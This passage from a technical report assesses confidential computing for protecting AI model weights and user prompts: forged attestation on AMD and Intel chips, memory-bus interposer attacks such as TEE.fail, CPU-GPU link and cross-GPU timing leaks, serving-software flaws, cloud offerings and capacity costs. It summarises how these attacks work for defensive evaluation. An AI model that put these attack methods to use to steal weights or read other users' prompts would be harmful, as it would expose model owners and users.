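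This helps only if the customer sets the right minimum firmware level. On the EPYC 9005 series, SEV firmware level 4 fixes RMPocalypse, but fixing Fabricked requires level 5. A verifier that accepts level 4 would send the key that decrypts the weights to a server that is still vulnerable to Fabricked.

Using only software, Shen and Qin defeated the scheme on the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), the first to support SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that the chip blocks reads of the fuses holding the root seed but not writes to them, and used this to recover the seed. With it, they could sign a valid report for any firmware version, including the newest.

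AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a previously disclosed vulnerability. That does not help customers, because the older flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. An operator can reload vulnerable firmware, recover the seed and forge reports that show the patched version. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan. Owners of valuable weights should refuse to release them to Milan processors, whatever patch level the report shows.

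### Physical attacks on the memory bus

The published physical attacks on server memory either make two addresses refer to the same memory location, which lets the host bypass the access checks, or record encrypted traffic and look for repeated values.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Changed size data on a memory module, which software alone can do in some cases | Access to protected memory through a second address | AMD issued mitigations |
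| Battering RAM (2025) | A cheap device between a DDR4 module and its socket | The same, but switched on after the start-up checks | Intel considers it out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | A device that records DDR4 traffic | Matches encrypted values to known data and breaks SGX | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device that records DDR5 traffic | Extracts keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines | AMD and Intel consider it out of scope |

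Even the newest Intel servers are exposed. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks apply to its third-generation Xeon processors, and TEE.fail extends WireTap's method to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the recording device in *Poster: TEE.fail* for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Schneier on Security quotes a report that the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement would stop someone who had only physical access, but an operator already controls the host's kernel.

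On a fully updated Intel server, the researchers recorded encrypted memory traffic while the machine signed an attestation report. Values that recurred in the calculation let them work out the signing key from a single signature. With that key, which Intel certifies for each platform, they could sign any TDX report they liked.

An attack on a Zen 5 server recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding on. It did not extract AMD's attestation key. Someone who steals an inference server's signing key this way could impersonate the server to its users and collect their prompts.

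#### What a forged CPU report does to GPU attestation

The GPU's attestation key stayed safe, but Chuang and colleagues didn't need it, because the link between the CPU and GPU attestation reports depends on the CPU's key. They forged the CPU's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. When they tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running programs under TDX, a language model interface passed NVIDIA's attestation while its workload ran without any protection.

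With a forged attestation report, the operator can use an ordinary machine to create the temporary key pair for the key release, receive the data key and decrypt all the weights. It can deceive users in the same way and read every prompt they send.

An attacker can take their time tapping one server, then use its stolen key to sign reports for software on any other machine. Securing the building where the model is supposed to run does not prevent this unless the verifier also checks which physical processor signed the report.

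#### Is "out of scope" a fair answer?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption on current processors. NVIDIA promises broader protection, which covers probes on the CPU's memory modules, but its design relies on AMD or Intel to protect that memory.

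The companies have a reasonable case. AMD stated this limit in its 2020 white paper, and stronger encryption would take up memory and bandwidth. The current protection also stops attacks that are probably much more common in a large cloud. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account from another country can't solder anything to a memory module. A rogue technician would have to get past cameras and access controls, and would also need control of the host's software.

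The case is much weaker when the operator is the adversary. The operator employs the guards, owns the cameras and can take a server offline without explaining why. It can also easily afford $1,000 of equipment, so the customer has to rely on the operator's reputation and the contract. Anyone who rents from a small or unknown provider because attestation supposedly makes trust unnecessary is relying on a promise that AMD and Intel explicitly decline to make.

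NVIDIA's reference design for running private models on customers' own servers has the same problem, because the customer has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing makes theft harder and gives an honest customer's staff no easy way to copy the model, but it is not enough to protect weights that are worth a few weeks of skilled work to steal.

Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify a server's location or accept only listed processors that they know are in secure buildings. Several blockchain services are adopting these checks. Both require customers to place some trust in a provider again, but they prevent a key stolen from an unlisted machine from working everywhere. Replacing deterministic encryption would be a better fix, but it would require new processors.

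### What leaks on the link between CPU and GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six paths data takes between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, and examined what a host could see or change on each. Their tests used SEV-SNP and NVIDIA driver versions 550 and 570.

| Path | What the host can see or change | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GPU System Processor | Message headers and queue positions, which it can also alter | Moderate: the commands themselves stay encrypted |
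| Memory transfers through that processor | Their approximate size, from how long they take | Low |
| Memory faults | A counter that increases with each fault | Low, since faults are rare |
| Unified memory | Queue positions and completion signals for SEC2, the GPU's security processor | Low to moderate: SEC2 rejects altered commands |
| Erasing GPU memory | The commands, and completion signals that it can alter | Moderate |
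| CUDA, which carries weights, prompts and kernel launches | Unknown, because the software is closed source | Unknown |

The first path gives the host the most information. Gu and colleagues write that a host could change the queue positions to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They do not demonstrate harm from this, and NVIDIA's anti-replay message counters should make the GPU reject a repeated command. A host that only makes commands fail gains nothing new, because it can always stop the machine.

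The timing leak on the second path is coarse. Among 4,394 transfers timed over the life of one virtual machine, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but the small sizes were hard to tell apart. These are small management transfers by the driver. The weights and prompts travel through the copy engines, so this leak reveals little about them.

False completion signals could matter more. When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 erases it and sends an unprotected completion signal. A host might therefore be able to make the driver treat memory as clean before it has been erased. The old data would still be inside the protected region, and the GPU erases all its memory before another customer uses it, so the main risk is that one program in the virtual machine reads data left by another. NVIDIA's newer drivers create an extra encryption key for the erasing commands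 but do not yet use it. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA plans to encrypt these commands later.

None of these findings exposed any weights or prompts. The largest gap is the CUDA path, because it carries the most valuable data and outsiders know the least about it. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the message headers and making command times uniform.

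### What encryption does not hide

The host can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. AES-GCM, the cipher on the PCIe link, produces output as long as its input, apart from a short tag. If an engine sends four bytes per token, the host can infer from a 40,000-byte copy that the prompt has about 10,000 tokens. During decode, the GPU returns a small message after each step, so the host can count the messages to learn the length of a reply. Serving many requests together makes these lengths harder to infer, but the host can also get information about them from the network traffic to each user.

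*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with no special privileges who rents one GPU in a server while the victim uses another. Both GPUs read and write CPU memory through the same memory controller, so the attacker's own reads slow down when the victim is busy. From those delays alone, the attacker could rank replies by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, for five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 (guessing would score 0.5), but only if the model's refusals were shorter than its answers.

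Another limit is that the attack failed on about a third of new victim processes. It also needs a model that keeps sending data to CPU memory. A production set-up of vLLM with a separate cache manager sent data in short bursts and did not leak measurably. The tests ran on ordinary servers, but encrypting the data would not stop two GPUs from competing for the same memory controller. Keeping the KV cache in GPU memory avoids that traffic, so it improves privacy as well as speed. Giving each tenant a separate memory controller nearly eliminated the signal.

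*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on a GPU that several tenants share. The researchers used NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU, and divided the GPU into partitions that are supposed to be isolated. The partitions share a driver and the counters used to decide when to move memory pages. By timing page moves, one tenant could identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model another was running and estimate the length of the other tenant's prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers object that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. Passing a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, with its own driver, avoids the kind of sharing that they exploited.

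The operator of a confidential server does not need such indirect methods, because it carries the traffic itself. A service can hide message lengths by padding prompts to a few standard sizes and sending replies in equal blocks at regular intervals. This wastes bandwidth and makes replies feel slower, so it is most useful when the length of an answer is itself sensitive.

### Flaws in the serving software

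An operator's easiest attack may be through the inference software rather than the hardware. The operator can sign up as an ordinary user of the model it hosts. If the inference engine has a flaw that a crafted request can trigger, the operator can send that request and run its own code inside the protected virtual machine, where the weights and other users' prompts are unencrypted. The intruder at NEAR AI got in through such a flaw in SGLang.

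A break-in of this kind could also allow attacks on the GPU, because code inside the virtual machine has direct access to it. Gu and colleagues note that published attacks on NVIDIA's hardware, such as spying through its caches or injecting code, usually assume that the attacker already has direct access to the GPU the victim is using.

Neither the CPU's report nor the GPU's gives a patch level for the inference engine, so the developer has to follow security announcements for every program in the image, rebuild it quickly and withdraw approval from the old version. The developer can reduce this work by removing programs the server does not need and by putting the code that reads users' requests in a separate process that cannot read the disk keys.

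## How ready is the technology for production use?

At the end of 2026, a company can rent a confidential virtual machine with one H100 as an ordinary cloud product. Blackwell and multi-GPU offers are newer and less common. A company that builds its own server should no longer need a patched kernel on either AMD or Intel, but it still has to match several firmware and software versions. It also has to confirm that the protection works, because a server responds to requests normally even when it is unprotected.

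### What customers can rent

| Offer | CPU protection | GPU | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud A3 | Intel TDX | One H100 | Preview in October 2024; generally available in Confidential Space by June 2026 |
| Google Cloud G4 | "AMD SEV" | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Preview in June 2026 |
| Google Cloud A4X Max | Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP | GB300 | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | AMD SEV-SNP | H100 | In use; Biderman and colleagues ran their tests on it |

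Google's confidential H100 machine comes in one size, with 26 virtual processors, 234 GB of memory and one GPU. An editor's note to Lugani and Porter's *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* (2024) dates the machine's preview to October 2024. Wang and colleagues later rented one in Google's us-central1-a zone.

Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that H100s were generally available in Confidential Space, a Google service in which several parties can pool data without revealing it to each other or to Google. It suits a developer and a customer who each have confidential information to protect. Intel Trust Authority can verify the environment instead of Google, so the customer does not have to rely on Google's assurances about its own machines.

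The Blackwell preview is available in every region that has the ordinary G4 machine. Customers can rent machines on demand, reserve capacity or use cheaper spot machines, which Google can take back at short notice. Spot machines suit batch work better than a chat service, because a replacement has to pass attestation and load the model weights again.

Lugani and Narjala write that the G4 uses "AMD SEV". If they mean the original SEV, the machine lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. They may be using the name for the whole SEV family, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists SEV and SEV-SNP as separate technologies. A model owner can find out whether the machine uses SEV-SNP by requiring an SEV-SNP attestation report before releasing a key.

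Google promises "minimal performance impact" on the G4 but gives no figure. In the closest measurement, Yin and Wang found that one set-up lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 under TDX.

Google is also working with Apple to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, on machines with TDX and Blackwell GPUs. Both companies evidently consider that combination fit for sensitive data. Those machines are for Apple, though, and the G4 that other customers can rent has AMD processors.

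The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026) lists Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. It doesn't give their GPU models, regions or prices, so a buyer has to ask each provider.

Customers who need several GPUs have fewer options. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, but the RTX PRO 6000 for single-GPU use only. The H100 and H200 can work in groups only in protected PCIe mode, which leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Google's A4X Max uses the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPUs, so customers cannot rely on TDX or SEV-SNP. Throughput tests from Intel and AMD servers are also a poor guide to its speed.

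Prices are the least documented part. Google gave none for confidential GPU machines in its June announcement. Cohere, which sells a finished service instead of a bare machine, charges nothing extra for encryption. Elsewhere, customers should compare the hourly rates of the confidential and ordinary versions of the same machine, because any premium comes on top of the lost throughput.

### Building a server

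A company with its own servers must prepare the host before starting its first confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, the server's firmware must enable SEV-SNP or TDX, and the kernel and hypervisor must support it. Secure boot, memory encryption and the IOMMU must also be in the expected state. The host then puts the GPU into confidential mode, which sometimes requires a reset, and reserves it for passthrough without loading a conflicting driver.

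NVIDIA has published a worked example for a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. NVIDIA specifies SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 or later and two kernel settings for the IOMMU. It refers the operator to the server maker's guide for the names of the BIOS options.

The example also labels the processors "Genoa", AMD's fourth EPYC generation, although the EPYC 9555 belongs to the fifth, Turin. This is probably a slip, but AMD lists security fixes separately for each generation, so an operator who trusted the label could set the wrong minimum firmware version.

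#### Patched kernels have mostly gone

Intel hosts used to need a modified Linux kernel. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA listed Linux 6.11 for Blackwell GPUs on AMD hosts, but a "vendor fork" of Linux 6.12 on Intel hosts. A company maintains a vendor fork outside the main Linux project, so the operator depends on that company for security fixes.

*Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, lists Ubuntu 25.10 with kernel 6.17 or later as the requirement for both AMD and Intel. In *Platform Support*, NVIDIA tells operators to keep that release's default kernel and configuration. Intel has therefore caught up with AMD on ordinary GPU passthrough, but Linux still lacks parts of trusted I/O on both platforms.

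Using Ubuntu 25.10 creates a new problem because Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, supports interim releases like this one for only nine months. Standard security updates for 25.10 ended in July 2026. An operator should ask NVIDIA or the server maker for a validated combination based on a long-term support release.

#### Matching the versions

Server makers test particular combinations of firmware and software and publish the ones that work. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* lists different sets for two similar machines. The server that Asad and Grunseid used for their benchmarks had a newer set:

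| Server | Host software | GPU board firmware | GPU driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo SR680a V3, fifth-generation Intel Xeon | Ubuntu 25.04 | 1.7.0 | 570.172.08 |
| Lenovo SR685a V3, fifth-generation AMD EPYC | Ubuntu 25.04 | 1.8.1 | 580.105.08 |
| Asad and Grunseid's server, Intel Xeon 6767P | Ubuntu 24.04.3, kernel 7.0.9, QEMU 11.0.0 | Not listed | 595.71.05 |

QEMU runs on the host and sets up the virtual machine's virtual hardware. Asad and Grunseid also list version 2025.02 of OVMF, the virtual machine's boot firmware, and version 2.0.14 of the TDX module.

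Validated sets can lag behind the features a customer wants. A user on NVIDIA's forum reported running eight B200s in one confidential virtual machine with driver version 590, but both Lenovo sets use older drivers. A company that buys a server to do this needs a newer driver than the guide lists, and may have to validate the combination itself.

Firmware problems can take a GPU out of service. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the Hopper board firmware can make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus at start-up in protected PCIe mode, and recommends 1.7.0. NVIDIA does not support downgrading from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator may therefore be unable to revert a bad update, so it makes sense to test it on one server before updating the rest.

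Every driver or firmware update also changes the attestation measurements, and the model owner has to approve the new values before the operator restarts the server. Security fixes make this a regular task, so the two parties need an agreed procedure.

### Limits on daily operation

An operator cannot mix confidential and ordinary work on one server's GPUs, because *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode. It also requires all of them to be assigned to one virtual machine, even for single-GPU passthrough. This second requirement conflicts with NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which describe one GPU for each confidential virtual machine, and is hard to reconcile with the worked example's eight cards in single-GPU mode. It may be specific to confidential containers, or a mistake. An operator who plans to sell a server's eight GPUs to eight customers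 should test that arrangement before buying.

Confidential mode also rules out sharing one GPU. NVIDIA normally supports sharing through MIG (Multi-Instance GPU), which divides the chip into isolated parts, and vGPU, which lets several virtual machines use one card. It supports neither in its profile for confidential servers. A small model that needs a quarter of a GPU therefore occupies a whole one, and the unused three quarters can cost far more than the slowdown that benchmarks measure.

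Confidential mode also makes it harder to find out why a server is slow. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts in this mode but turns off GPU tracing. NVIDIA disables tracing because detailed timings could leak protected data. Operators can still profile the CPU inside the virtual machine, mark sections of their own code with timestamps and measure total throughput. For more detailed profiling, they need a test server in developer mode, which adds its own overhead and should never receive real weights or prompts.

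A GPU can also get stuck in a degraded state. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, a GPU in this state reported 100% utilisation and drew more power while producing fewer tokens, and only a reboot fixed it. They attribute this to earlier programs that had several CUDA contexts open at once. The GPU would look healthy if operators tracked only utilisation, so they should track tokens per second too.

That finding raises a concern about Yin and Wang's fastest model loader, which gets its speed from eight contexts working in parallel. Neither team reports whether the loader can leave a GPU in this state. If it can, the operator would lose the minutes saved on loading to reboots. With vLLM's default loader, each reboot of a server running GPT-OSS-120B takes about five minutes.

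Operators need spare machines for planned maintenance on confidential GPU servers. According to Lugani and Narjala, Google can now move some running confidential virtual machines to other hardware without interrupting them, but the feature covers C3D machines, which have no GPUs. A confidential GPU erases its memory at every reset, so the operator has to start a second server, load the model there and redirect users before stopping the first.

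### A server that works may still be unprotected

Wang and colleagues ran their H100 benchmark with Secure Boot disabled, and say they make no claim about the security of the set-up. Under Secure Boot, a machine's firmware refuses to start a boot loader or kernel without a trusted signature. The benchmark results remain valid, because a signature check at start-up does not affect tokens per second. But a production system that copied the configuration would lack this safeguard.

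How much that matters depends on whether anyone checks the attestation report. A model owner who checks its measurements would notice a replaced kernel, signed or not. If nobody does, a host could start a kernel of its choice and the server would still answer requests normally. Secure Boot cannot replace this check, because a validly signed kernel may be old and have known flaws.

NVIDIA requires the host to confirm secure boot, memory encryption and the GPU's firmware before launch. These checks help an honest operator avoid failed launches, but they prove nothing to a customer who distrusts the operator, since the host could skip them or report false results.

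Moving to confidential computing takes more work than NVIDIA's marketing suggests. Its product page says that companies can secure a workload "with a few keystrokes". According to the Q&A further down the page, many workloads need no code changes, but the infrastructure must follow a supported configuration, and confidential computing does not certify a workload by itself. A hospital or bank would still need its own compliance review.

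### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA announced a version without a hypervisor, called Confidential Bare Metal. A developer rents a whole server from a cloud company and runs software directly on the hardware. Sina reports that the design combines hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, and leaves the developer in control of the software. According to NVIDIA, the developer operates and verifies the machine and does not have to trust the infrastructure provider.

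The technology suits companies that fill entire servers, such as developers of frontier models, but offers little to a customer who needs one GPU. Cohere plans to add it to Model Vault. NVIDIA has also extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors.

Without a hypervisor, the operator loses its most convenient way to read a customer's memory, and the server spends no time on hypervisor calls. The operator still owns the building, the circuit boards and the controllers that manage the server remotely. Neither Sina's report nor NVIDIA's product page explains how the design keeps those controllers out or whether the CPU encrypts its memory. Until NVIDIA documents this and someone measures the speed, a developer cannot judge whether bare metal protects weights better than a confidential virtual machine.

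### Running the model on the CPU alone

A small model with few users may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel servers, under TDX and the older SGX. The processors had AMX, built-in units for multiplying matrices. Earlier work found that AMX could speed up language models two to six times.

On one processor, SGX added 4.8 to 6.2% overhead compared with an unprotected server, and TDX added 5.5 to 10.7%. An ordinary virtual machine added 1.8 to 5.4% by itself, so encryption and isolation caused only part of TDX's overhead. TDX was still easier to use because it runs a standard Linux system, while SGX needed an extra software layer that did not handle every program smoothly.

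The choice of inference software affected speed more than TDX did. With the 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM took about 50% longer than Intel's extension for PyTorch, and Hugging Face's library took about twice as long. An operator who keeps a slow default could lose far more speed to it than to TDX.

Performance was worse for larger models. On two processors, the TDX overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, because data moving between the processors had to be encrypted and TDX did not keep each processor's data in the memory closest to it. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly human reading speed. The smaller models met the target comfortably on one processor.

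#### When is a CPU cheaper?

Chrapek and colleagues conclude that CPUs with AMX can be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s. Whether this holds for a particular service depends on its traffic. If a server costs *p* dollars an hour and produces *r* tokens a second, a million tokens cost

1,000,000 × *p* / (3,600 × *r*).

A CPU server at a tenth of the GPU's price is cheaper per token if it produces more than a tenth of the GPU's tokens. It may well do so with one user at a time, because most of the GPU's capacity is then idle. The GPU becomes more competitive as it handles more requests at once. In Asad and Grunseid's unprotected test of Qwen3-8B on a B200, increasing simultaneous requests from 16 to 64 nearly tripled the output. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, the H100's confidential overhead also shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

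CPUs are therefore a sensible choice for an internal tool with a small model and occasional users, but a poor one for a busy public service or a large model.

Chrapek and colleagues also argue that CPUs can be more secure than GPUs. A CPU-only server has no PCIe link to a GPU and no unencrypted GPU memory, and its owner has to trust one fewer chip maker. The advantage is doubtful against a physical attacker, because the weights and the KV cache stay in removable memory modules like those the TEE.fail researchers tapped.

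### How many extra servers?

A fleet that needs *N* unprotected servers at full load needs

*N* / (1 − *L*)

confidential ones, rounded up, where *L* is the throughput loss. Published tests support losses of about 3% for an eight-GPU B200 server with patched software, 15% for Mistral-7B on an H100, and 35% for a small model on a B200 without the patches. Suppose a company needs 100 unprotected servers, and each costs a hypothetical $35,000 a year, or about $4 an hour:

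| Throughput loss | Servers needed | Extra servers | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 104 | 4 | $140,000 |
| 15% | 118 | 18 | $630,000 |
| 35% | 154 | 54 | $1,890,000 |

The extra cost grows faster than the loss because the additional servers are slower too. Reducing the loss from 35% to 3% would save this company 50 servers, or $1.75 million a year, which would easily pay for engineers to maintain a patched inference engine. Rounding up to whole servers matters more for a company with five servers, which would need six at a loss of either 3% or 15% and eight at 35%.

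A higher rental price multiplies the effect. If the confidential version costs a fraction *m* more per hour, the total cost rises by a factor of

(1 + *m*) / (1 − *L*).

With a 10% premium and a 15% loss, the company pays about 29% more for the same output.

Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar H100 servers to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity at first, then test with their own traffic. This covers throughput losses of 13 to 20%, which fits their results. It would not be enough for a small model on a Blackwell GPU with unpatched software, where a 35% loss requires 54% more capacity.

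Companies that already keep spare capacity may not need to buy anything at first. A fleet that reaches 60% of its capacity in its busiest hour would reach 62% with a 3% throughput loss, 71% with a 15% loss and 92% with a 35% loss. At 92%, a small rise in traffic or one failed server could make requests queue.
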